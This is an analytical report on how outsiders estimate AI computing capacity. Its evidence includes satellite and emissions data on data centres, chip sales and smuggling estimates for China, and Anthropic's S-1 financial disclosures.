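Khazna's announcement on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground was accurate. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, images from 28 May and 10 June still show mostly foundations, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in late August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but on the ordinary meaning, the announcement was about four months early.

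The schedule changed too. In October 2024 Khazna promised to have the data centre operational by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it expected to complete an "initial project phase" in December 2026. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, according to FAS, so the first schedule was doubtful even before any images contradicted it.

### Whether the site is running

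Ordinary images are much better at showing what equipment a company has installed than whether the equipment is running, because a working data centre looks almost the same as an idle one once construction ends. At Omaha, Epoch AI dates the start of operations at Building 3 to 30 June 2026 because an image from 15 May showed only minor work left. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody had seen the building in operation.

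Heat is a more direct sign. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run constantly. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones. Satellites may soon make thermal imaging easier. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched one that can take thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres.

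Exhaust gases can also reveal activity when a data centre has its own power plant. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) uses TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over the United States every hour, to study the gas turbines that power Colossus 2. Each TEMPO pixel covers about 2 by 4.5 kilometres, so a single reading can't separate the turbines' exhaust from the rest of Memphis's pollution.

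The researchers rotated each reading so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged two weeks of readings. This strengthened the plume from the turbines and blurred everything else. They subtracted the pattern measured before the turbines arrived, then estimated emissions from the remaining plume's width and strength and the wind speed. To check the method, they applied it to seven power plants that measure their own emissions. The estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so the researchers scaled up the Colossus 2 results accordingly.

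A plume of nitrogen oxides first appeared in December 2025, at about 530 kilograms an hour. After February, emissions averaged 870 kilograms an hour, with a standard error of 165. Emissions rose later than the number of turbines did, a lag that counting turbines alone would have missed. Gauld and colleagues take it as a sign that xAI was running only part of what it had installed.

Emissions can't easily be converted into megawatts, however, because the amount emitted per unit of electricity depends on the turbine and how much power it is producing. The paper gives 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour for turbines without pollution controls, but the researchers calculated this by dividing emissions by the turbines' full rated capacity. If the turbines ran at half power, the true figure would be twice as high. Using 0.93 to estimate the power they produced would therefore be circular.

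The method also works only on turbines with high emissions. In late July 2026, just 14 of the 69 turbines had equipment to remove nitrogen oxides. The permanent turbines that xAI has permission to build should emit about 47 kilograms an hour in total, too little for TEMPO to detect. If xAI replaces the temporary turbines as planned, TEMPO could stop detecting the plume even if the data centre uses as much power as before.

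### The case against relying on images

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. By FAS's summary, they argued that the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to determine from above. FAS replies that images can still verify construction and visible equipment, and support broad estimates of capacity.

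The two positions are closer than they sound. The Colossus 2 estimates suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about estimating power capacity, at least for large sites with visible cooling. But FAS itself reports that Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus 1 ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, around a published figure of 300 MW. Estimates that imprecise could show that Musk's claim of a gigawatt was wrong, but they couldn't distinguish 250 MW from 350 MW.

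The sceptics are still right about chips. Epoch AI estimates that each of the first three buildings at Omaha has 79 MW of IT power, but that the first has about 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third has 111,000. It expects a fifth building, also of 79 MW, to have about 400,000. The differences come from its assumptions about which generation of Google's chips each building holds. If those assumptions were wrong, its estimate of computing capacity could be several times too high or too low, even if it counted the cooling towers perfectly.

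As chips improve, tracking only power misses a large part of the growth in computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since 2024 (about 2.3 times a year), while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months (about 3.3 times a year).

Images also cannot show who uses a data centre, and AI developers often rent from cloud companies under secret terms. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user at Omaha but marks this as speculative. It lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of Colossus 2, but images cannot show how they divide the chips.

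### The data centres nobody has found

Some large sites, such as Amazon's standard buildings, are hard to measure because their cooling equipment is hidden. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building. Changes to cooling equipment can also complicate estimates. Between July and September 2025, Epoch AI lowered its estimate for Colossus 1 from 340 to 268 MW because xAI had removed some chillers while it was still adding cooling towers. By November the estimate was back at 340 MW. Someone relying on a single image from September could have concluded that the data centre was shrinking.

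Small sites are more likely to go unnoticed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. FAS concentrates on data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may be inside ordinary commercial buildings. It also doubts that analysts can find even large data centres in images without some idea of where to look. The 10 MW limit is therefore optimistic for an outsider with a small budget. A company that spread a gigawatt over a hundred 10 MW buildings would be much harder to track than xAI, which put most of its chips in two places.

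Epoch AI's database grew from 13 American sites in November 2025, with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, to 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44%. By 3 December the estimate was 46%. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest, which explains some of the missing capacity.

Multiplying the database's computing capacity by about 2.2 gives an estimate of the world total, but the 90% interval for the database's coverage is 30% to 79%, so the right multiplier could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.3. Better images of known sites would barely narrow this range, because much of the uncertainty is about how many chips exist elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates its coverage by comparing the database with records of chip sales, which include chips in buildings that nobody has identified.

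## Chip sales, purchases and trade records

A chip adds to its maker's revenue wherever it ends up, so analysts can count sales without finding the building that houses it. But chip companies mostly report revenue rather than units sold, so analysts have to convert that revenue into a number of chips.

### From revenue to chips

The basic calculation is a division, done separately for each type of chip:

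number of chips = revenue from that type / average price

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its "compute" revenue every quarter, separately from the networking equipment that links chips. It doesn't regularly break that revenue down by chip model, so Epoch AI infers the mix from remarks on earnings calls and takes prices from press reports and analysts.

The quarter that ended in April 2025 makes a good example because Nvidia gave more detail than usual. Sales of the H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, came to $4.6 billion, or about 13% of compute revenue, which puts the total near $35 billion. Blackwell chips made up nearly 70%. Most of the remainder must have come from the H100 and H200, of the older Hopper generation. Epoch AI's price ranges then give these results:

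| Chip | Revenue | Assumed price | Chips sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $24.5 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 580,000–740,000 | 1.46–1.86 million |
| H100 and H200 | $5.9 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 200,000–270,000 | 0.20–0.27 million |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000–13,000 | 350,000–460,000 | 0.05–0.07 million |
| All | $35 billion | – | 1.1–1.5 million | 1.7–2.2 million |

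The H20 accounts for almost a third of the chips but only about 3% of the computing capacity. Mistakes about the rest of the mix matter less. If Blackwell's share were 60% and the H100 and H200 made up the difference, total capacity would be only about 5% lower.

Prices are harder to estimate. Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of the revenue comes from other components. The largest buyers also pay around 5–10% less than smaller cloud companies. The table doesn't subtract the 1–5% of compute revenue that comes from software and cloud services, so its totals are slightly too high.

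An out-of-date price can cause a larger error. Epoch AI uses the revenue and unit sales published by Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, to calculate that the company sold about 110,000 data-centre chips in 2025 at an average of 58,760 yuan. An analyst who had only the revenue and the 2024 price of 46,560 yuan would have estimated 139,000 chips, which is 26% too many. Unit sales can also mislead if they include other kinds of chips. Of the roughly 39,000 chips Cambricon sold in 2024, about 14,000 were cheap ones for small devices.

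Google's chips, called TPUs, have no market price, because Google designs them for its own data centres and buys them from Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on them in 2025, then works out a price from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin:

price = production cost / (1 − margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin. Epoch AI's margin range of 50% to 65% would put the price between $2,000 and about $2,860. Epoch AI's median price for the newest TPU in the dataset is $12,000, but one research firm put it at $8,000. At that lower price, the same spending would buy 1.5 times as many chips.

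### Supply limits and buyers' budgets

Scarce components limit how many chips a company can make. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor, and an advanced packaging process that joins the two. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of this memory, so a supply of 141 million gigabytes would be enough for at most a million H200s.

Memory is the main limit on chip production at Huawei, China's largest AI chip maker. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. To estimate the maximum number of chips Huawei can make from such figures, an analyst also has to know about stockpiles and smuggled components. Huawei imported both memory and processor dies until the US tightened its export controls.

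Buyers' capital spending can help check estimates of their share of chip sales. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before, even though Meta was investing heavily in AI. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share for 2025 to about 13%. This check is much weaker for Amazon, which also builds warehouses, and for Google, which spends heavily on its own chips.

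Comparing a reported purchase with chip prices and the buyer's capital spending can also show that the report is implausible. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Blackwell chips for Abilene. At under $50,000 a chip, including networking, the chips should have cost about $20 billion. Oracle's capital spending in the year to November 2025 was only about $35 billion. The $40 billion may have included buildings or a later expansion.

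### Epoch AI's totals

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public dataset, applies these methods to the main chip designers. It puts total sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than half of them sold that year. Most of its 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the median. The dataset leaves out smaller designers, which Epoch AI thinks account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. It also does not subtract retired chips.

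The stock of chips roughly tripled in 2025, to about 20 million. If it grew as fast in 2026, it would reach about 60 million by the end of that year, so the 20 million figure is best quoted with its date.

A companion dataset breaks down the chips by owner. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, about a quarter of the world total, because of its TPUs.

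Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals don't account for its bookkeeping mistakes. In April 2026 it found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the total in the owners dataset by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes separate estimates of the computing capacity that the largest AI developers use, whether owned or rented.

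### Checking estimates against companies' own figures

In late 2024 the research firm Omdia estimated how many Hopper chips Nvidia's largest customers had bought that year. It put Microsoft at 485,000, Meta at 224,000, Amazon at 196,000, Google at 169,000 and Oracle at 125,000, for a total of about 1.2 million.

Nvidia's earnings reports offer a rough check on Omdia's total. Nvidia attributed about 45% of its data-centre revenue to cloud providers in the quarter to July 2024, and about 50% to large cloud providers in the quarter to January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hoppers in 2024, so the cloud providers' share would be between 1.2 and 1.35 million. At first sight, Omdia's total fits this range well.

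Omdia's total includes Meta, but Epoch AI takes Nvidia's "large cloud providers" to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, since Meta doesn't run a large cloud business. Without Meta, Omdia's total falls to 975,000, or 72% to 80% of the figure implied by Nvidia's statements. Omdia's number for Meta also looks low, because Meta had announced plans to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, though it never confirmed buying them. Omdia probably undercounted, but its ratios between companies are more reliable, and they closely match a separate Bloomberg estimate. Epoch AI uses these ratios to divide up Nvidia's sales.

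Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave a more direct reference value when he disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Huang counted each Blackwell as two because it contains two pieces of silicon, so the Blackwell figure corresponds to 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, or 1.08 and 0.85 times Nvidia's figures. If each Blackwell is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, the model's total computing capacity is 0.93 times Nvidia's, since the two errors partly cancel out. This is a good result, but not a fully independent test, because Epoch AI had adjusted its Hopper prices in light of Huang's statement.

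The estimate for Amazon was much less accurate. In January 2026 Epoch AI published a figure of 2.5 million for Trainium2, Amazon's own AI chip, which was 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon reported a month later. Epoch AI had started from satellite images and company statements about two data centres, which together held about a million of the chips. It then had to guess what share of all Trainium2s those two sites held. The million was a sound minimum, and most of the error came from using that guess to scale it up to a total.

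A forecast based on packaging capacity did better. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley predicted that Amazon's supplier would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year, which is consistent with Amazon's cumulative total of 1.4 million. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has, so outsiders can't check the dataset's TPU figures in the same way.

### Chips sold but not yet running

Chips can be sold months before anyone uses them. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers rather than to the final owner. The assembler then has to build and ship the servers, and the owner has to install them in a building with enough power.

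CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that it took about three months after delivery to start earning money from its hardware. By late 2025 it could deploy more than 50,000 Blackwell chips within weeks of getting access to a finished data centre. Epoch AI therefore uses a lag for CoreWeave that falls from one quarter in early 2025 to about five weeks by the end of the year.

At the end of 2025, some of CoreWeave's chips were still waiting for power. Epoch AI estimates that the company owned about 520,000 chips and was running 497,000, which leaves 23,000 in storage. The same page gives the number waiting as 79,000, but that fits the totals only if it is counted in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips.

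Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. On that assumption, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were running. With a lag of two quarters, only about 12 million were. Counting every sold chip as running would overstate the running total by a factor of 1.25 or 1.67, respectively. The gap is large because sales were growing so fast that many of the chips were only a few months old.

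The lag also affects estimates of market share. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is 11% of 16 million but 14% of 12 million.

### China's four sources of chips

Sales records are least useful for China, because US export controls ban many of the sales that analysts would want to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total by adding up four sources:

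| Source | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| All | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. The largest source, rented chips, is also the least certain. Chinese companies can generally rent chips in other countries without breaking US rules. ChinaTalk had to piece together the amount from reports and tender documents about data centres, many of them in Southeast Asia. Sales records list those chips under the American or Malaysian company that bought them, so they count towards the capacity that China can use but not towards what it owns.

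A second ChinaTalk article started from the computing capacity that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers compared notes only after finishing. Their agreement is some reassurance, but the ranges are so wide that the two estimates could easily be close by luck.

Estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of four. SemiAnalysis put it at 805,000 chips in 2025, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000. Epoch AI suggests the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

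Computing capacity also depends on the mix of chips. The bank Bernstein's estimate of 700,000 chips is only 13% below SemiAnalysis's, but it includes far fewer of the more powerful 910C. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, Bernstein's figure comes to about 390,000 H100-equivalents and SemiAnalysis's to about 550,000, so the gap in computing capacity is 30%.

### Smuggling and customs records

A customs record shows where a declared shipment of chips arrived, but not where the chips went next. If a company imports a server into Malaysia and then smuggles it into China, the official figures will still count it as a Malaysian import.

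Comparing a company's chip imports with the chips at its sites can sometimes reveal that some are unaccounted for. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The remaining chips, roughly 50,000, may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

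Smugglers can deceive inspectors too. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee cites an investigation by The Information that found smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other servers before an inspection.

Researchers have no reliable border count, so they extrapolate from known cases. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Its full model, which also used press investigations, gave a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

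Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first adds up alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The result depends mostly on the assumed detection rate, since each chip found represents 1.25 smuggled chips if investigators find 80% of them, but ten if they find 10%. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Combined, the two estimates give a median of 660,000 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

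This combined range is narrower than either of the two it combines, partly because Epoch AI averaged random draws from both models. Averaging reduces error when the errors are independent, but both models use several of the same cases, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

The similarity of the published estimates is also weaker support for them because they share a source. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figures for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its seller model from CNAS. All of the estimates are sensitive to new diversion cases. When US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

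### DeepSeek and Horinger

Estimates for a single Chinese company rest on even less evidence. Outsiders have long disputed how many chips the AI developer DeepSeek has. In 2026 a transcript leaked in which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, described its computing infrastructure to investors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examined what the company could realistically do with the resources it reported. The transcript is more specific than most evidence, but it is still the company's own account, given to investors whose money it wants. Anyone estimating DeepSeek's chip count also has to specify whether it covers the chips in one training run, all the chips the company owns, or rented chips as well.

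DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in its next data centre, according to people familiar with the plan cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). These chips don't yet count as deployment because their installation is only planned.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study Huawei's own data centre in the same region, at Horinger. They describe it as one of the largest in China by AI computing capacity, with about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

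Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that three buildings were operating by August 2026, with 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Part of the evidence that they were operating is the coloured streaks that moving fan blades leave in the images. Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models, which suggests that much of the site is for AI.

The images don't show how many of the racks are in use, so Epoch AI assumes about 76%, the reported rate for the whole Horinger district. Cottier and Bye put the site's IT power for AI at up to 286 MW. 76% of that is 217 MW, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects once a fourth building opens in late December. If Huawei uses a larger share of its racks than its neighbours do, the estimate is too low.

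Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1,230 at Abilene. An analyst who measured Horinger's power correctly but assumed it had Abilene's chips would overstate its computing capacity by a factor of 2.6.

The study doesn't establish how many chips China has. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 710,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025. Even if every chip at Horinger dated from those two years, the 81,000 H100-equivalents there would be only 11% of that total. Most of Huawei's chips must therefore be in data centres that outsiders have yet to measure, or not yet installed.

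## Company accounts and share-offering documents

Company accounts can show what customers pay for an AI service and what its developer pays for computing. People who buy shares in an offering can sue if the S-1, the offering document filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, contains a material misstatement. That makes an S-1 more reliable than a leaked presentation, but companies can still choose some of what they disclose.

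### What an S-1 contains

An S-1 includes audited annual accounts, more recent interim accounts, the main risks to the business, and the company's material contracts, meaning those that would matter to an investor. Companies with annual revenue below $1.235 billion can provide fewer years of audited accounts, according to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), which pieced together Anthropic's finances from public records.

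The SEC can ask for more information, but it doesn't vouch for the figures. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the document is incomplete and that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of it. Auditors checked the 2025 accounts, but *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the interim accounts to September 2026 are unaudited.

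The first public version of a share-offering document can have large gaps. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic left its total computing commitments blank in the S-1 it published on 26 October. The company also gave third-quarter revenue only as a ratio, 86 times that of the fourth quarter of 2024. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, used the earlier quarter's revenue of $197 million to calculate a third-quarter figure of about $16.9 billion.

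Some readers accused Anthropic of hiding a poor quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, replied that 26 days was too little time to prepare full accounts and predicted they would appear in the next amendment. Anthropic published them on 2 November, reporting revenue of $16.956 billion.

*Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but that Anthropic had not disclosed how much it earned through each or paid to each. It also had not filed its contracts to buy computing from those companies. Without the contracts, outsiders can see roughly how much Anthropic has promised to spend, but not how much computing it will get or when.

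### The SpaceX contract

SpaceX's S-1 revealed Anthropic's largest known computing contract five months before Anthropic's own S-1. Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing at the Memphis data centres. Anthropic was still private and had no duty to publish the terms, but SpaceX had to consider what its future shareholders needed to know, which clearly included a customer worth $15 billion a year.

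When a developer is private or much larger than its supplier or customer, the other company's filings are worth checking. A contract that a large developer can treat as routine may account for most of a small supplier's business.

The disclosed price is hard to convert into a number of chips because sources disagree about what the contract covers. Smalera describes it as exclusive access to Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. At that number, Anthropic would pay up to about $5,700 a month per chip, or $7.80 an hour. But the investment site inter.capital says the contract also covers Colossus 2, which would lower the price per chip. An analyst who used the higher price to estimate the chips in other contracts could greatly underestimate their number.

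The total value of the contract is also easy to overstate. Three years at $1.25 billion a month comes to $45 billion, although Anthropic paid a reduced rate in May and June, according to Analytics Drift's *Today's signal*. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so at any time Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion, one-twelfth of that total. The contract is good evidence that Anthropic expected to need the chips in 2026, but much weaker evidence of what it expected to need in 2029.

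Suppliers' accounts can also provide indirect evidence. Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis noticed that the operating margin of Amazon's cloud business rose 2.13 percentage points in a quarter, while margins at its rivals were flat or falling. They attributed this mainly to customers spending more on Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon. They may be right, but estimating Claude's sales from the margin would be risky, because a margin can also rise when a company cuts costs or spreads the cost of its servers over more years.

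Profits are even less useful for estimating deployment. Smalera cites a Fortune report that about half of the recent AI profit gains at Amazon and Google came from revaluing their shares in Anthropic. Those gains depended on what investors thought Anthropic was worth, and could have occurred without any increase in the use of Claude.

### Why a commitment is not capacity in use

Anthropic's amended filing lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the commitments would take 40 years to meet. Much of the money is for data centres that don't exist yet, and Rijo reports that the spending will be spread over about two decades.

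Tully added up seven contracts in the first version of the filing and got $630 billion. Of this, 70%, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay it whether or not it uses the computing. This makes the non-cancellable contracts better evidence of future capacity than the SpaceX contract, but the suppliers still have to build the data centres, and delays like those at Abilene could postpone Anthropic's use of them.

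Computing bought under a signed contract can also take months to arrive. FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing from SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of it in December, 2.5 times the monthly price disclosed in May. Anyone who read the filing in October and took the $3.1 billion as a measure of current use would have overestimated it, because full delivery was still about two months away.

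Actual spending on computing is a better guide to usage, but prices vary. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss partly to $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, which it said cost significantly more than the same computing under long contracts. According to a leak cited by FutureSearch, it earned $1.70 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing that quarter. If so, it spent about $10 billion on computing, up nearly 80% from the second quarter. Its capacity probably grew much less, because about half of that spending was on the more expensive short-notice computing.

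Capital spending would be a worse measure. Anthropic rented nearly all its computing in the first half of 2026, so its capital spending was just $482 million, according to Tully. Anthropic now plans to buy some chips and install them in data centres that others operate. Its capital spending could then rise sharply even if it used no more chips than before.

### Earlier estimates of Anthropic's finances

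Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In the second quarter, it had revenue of $11.6 billion and operating income of $974 million. A larger loss in the first quarter left it with an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year.

Anthropic's net loss for the half-year was far larger, at $80.7 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares. The net loss therefore has almost no bearing on how much people used Claude.

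In May, before the filing, the Wall Street Journal obtained investor materials in which Anthropic projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $900B Valuation Bid Makes More Sense Now* notes that the projected profit left out stock-based pay. The $974 million profit in the filing subtracts that cost, so the two are not comparable. Anthropic's adjusted operating income is a closer match because it leaves out stock-based pay, though it also leaves out non-cash donations. It was 19% of revenue, or about $2.2 billion, which is four times the projection.

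Fortune (2026) reported that Bloomberg saw further documents in August, which showed preliminary second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion. Those documents came after the quarter had ended, so their accuracy is little evidence of how well anyone can forecast.

SemiAnalysis built a model of Anthropic's finances from estimates for each product, price tier and type of customer. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) wrote in July, in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, that a Wall Street Journal article had confirmed the model's accuracy. But the Journal's figures came from what Anthropic had told investors, so agreement with them was weaker evidence than a match with audited accounts. The model may have been independent of the leaked figures at first, but by July SemiAnalysis staff had seen Anthropic's projections.

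The table compares the main estimates with what Anthropic filed.

| Measure, 2026 | Estimate | Filed figure | Ratio | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-quarter revenue | $4.8 billion | $4.73 billion | 1.01 | May leak |
| Second-quarter revenue | $10.9 billion | $11.56 billion | 0.94 | May leak |
| Second-quarter operating profit | $559 million | $974 million | 0.57 | May leak; definitions differ |
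| The same, adjusted | $559 million | about $2.2 billion | 0.25 | May leak; closer definitions |
| Second-quarter revenue | over $11.5 billion | $11.56 billion | 1.00 | August leak |
| Third-quarter profit | over $1 billion | loss of $567 million | – | SemiAnalysis's model, after the May leak |
| Third-quarter revenue | $16.9 billion | $16.96 billion | 1.00 | Ratio in Anthropic's first filing |

Three of the first four ratios are below 1, and the exception is for a quarter that had already ended. A company raising money has a reason to set targets it can beat, although it might also be expected to exaggerate its prospects. Anthropic was similarly cautious when it told investors that its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. The run rate reached $65 billion.

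The profit estimates did much worse than the revenue estimates because profit is the difference between two large numbers. Suppose a company expects revenue of $11 billion and costs of $10.4 billion. If revenue turns out 5% higher and costs stay the same, its profit nearly doubles, from $600 million to $1.15 billion.

SemiAnalysis's forecast for the third quarter may be right or wrong depending on what it meant by profit. Under standard accounting, Anthropic lost $567 million, but that loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. It would have made about $1.4 billion without those charges, and about $2.5 billion without stock-based pay as well. An outsider modelling sales by product had little chance of predicting the donations, which have nothing to do with how widely customers use Claude.

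FutureSearch's main forecasts can't be tested yet because they are for May 2027. They have followed Anthropic's own disclosures fairly closely, so they don't provide independent support for Anthropic's numbers. In June, the median forecast for Anthropic's May 2027 run rate was $93 billion. It rose to $140 billion in August after Anthropic disclosed the $65 billion figure, fell to $112 billion in October after reports of slower growth, and was $128 billion by mid-November.

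FutureSearch has graded only one of its numerical forecasts so far, the one for the date of Anthropic's share sale. The median forecast was 24 November, and Anthropic set the price on 18 November, exactly at the early end of the 80% range. This was easier to forecast than revenue because filing rules and the record of earlier share sales had already narrowed the likely dates by late October, when FutureSearch last updated the forecast.

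### From revenue to use

Even an accurate revenue figure is an imperfect measure of use because prices change. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, but price cuts and discounts reduced the third-quarter figure by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without those cuts and discounts, revenue would have grown by about 52%. If a developer halved its prices and customers doubled their use in response, its revenue would not change.

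Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months, that is roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion. This revenue is valid evidence of past activity because the customers did use Claude, but FutureSearch notes that Anthropic is now cutting them off.

The S-1 also reports that more than 11,900 customers each provided at least $100,000 of revenue over the twelve months to September 2026, up from 950 a year earlier. In the summer the Financial Times had reported 6,000 such customers, based on investor materials, according to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison. The two figures are compatible if the earlier one was a few months old, since the number had been doubling about every three and a half months. Neither figure shows how many people used Claude, because a firm with ten heavy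 users and one with ten thousand occasional users could each spend $100,000.

### What run rates hide

Anthropic's S-1 gives the company's formula for its run rate:

run rate = 13 × usage fees over 28 days + 12 × one month's subscription fees

By January 2026 Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $9 billion, about twice its audited 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. GDN Online's *Anthropic revenue surges 14 fold in Q2* put revenue "in all of 2025" at roughly $10 billion. That figure is probably a run rate mistaken for a year's revenue.

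Anthropic's accounts show revenue of about $2.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or $8.2 billion a year, as one would expect shortly before its run rate passed $9 billion. Other writers had suspected that the run rates were invented. Where's Your Ed At's *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* compared leaked figures with a remark by Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, and argued that, if the leaks were true, Anthropic had made over 90% of its lifetime revenue in the first quarter of 2026. In the accounts, that quarter's share was about 48%, because Anthropic had earned about $5 billion by the end of 2025 and $4.7 billion in the next quarter.

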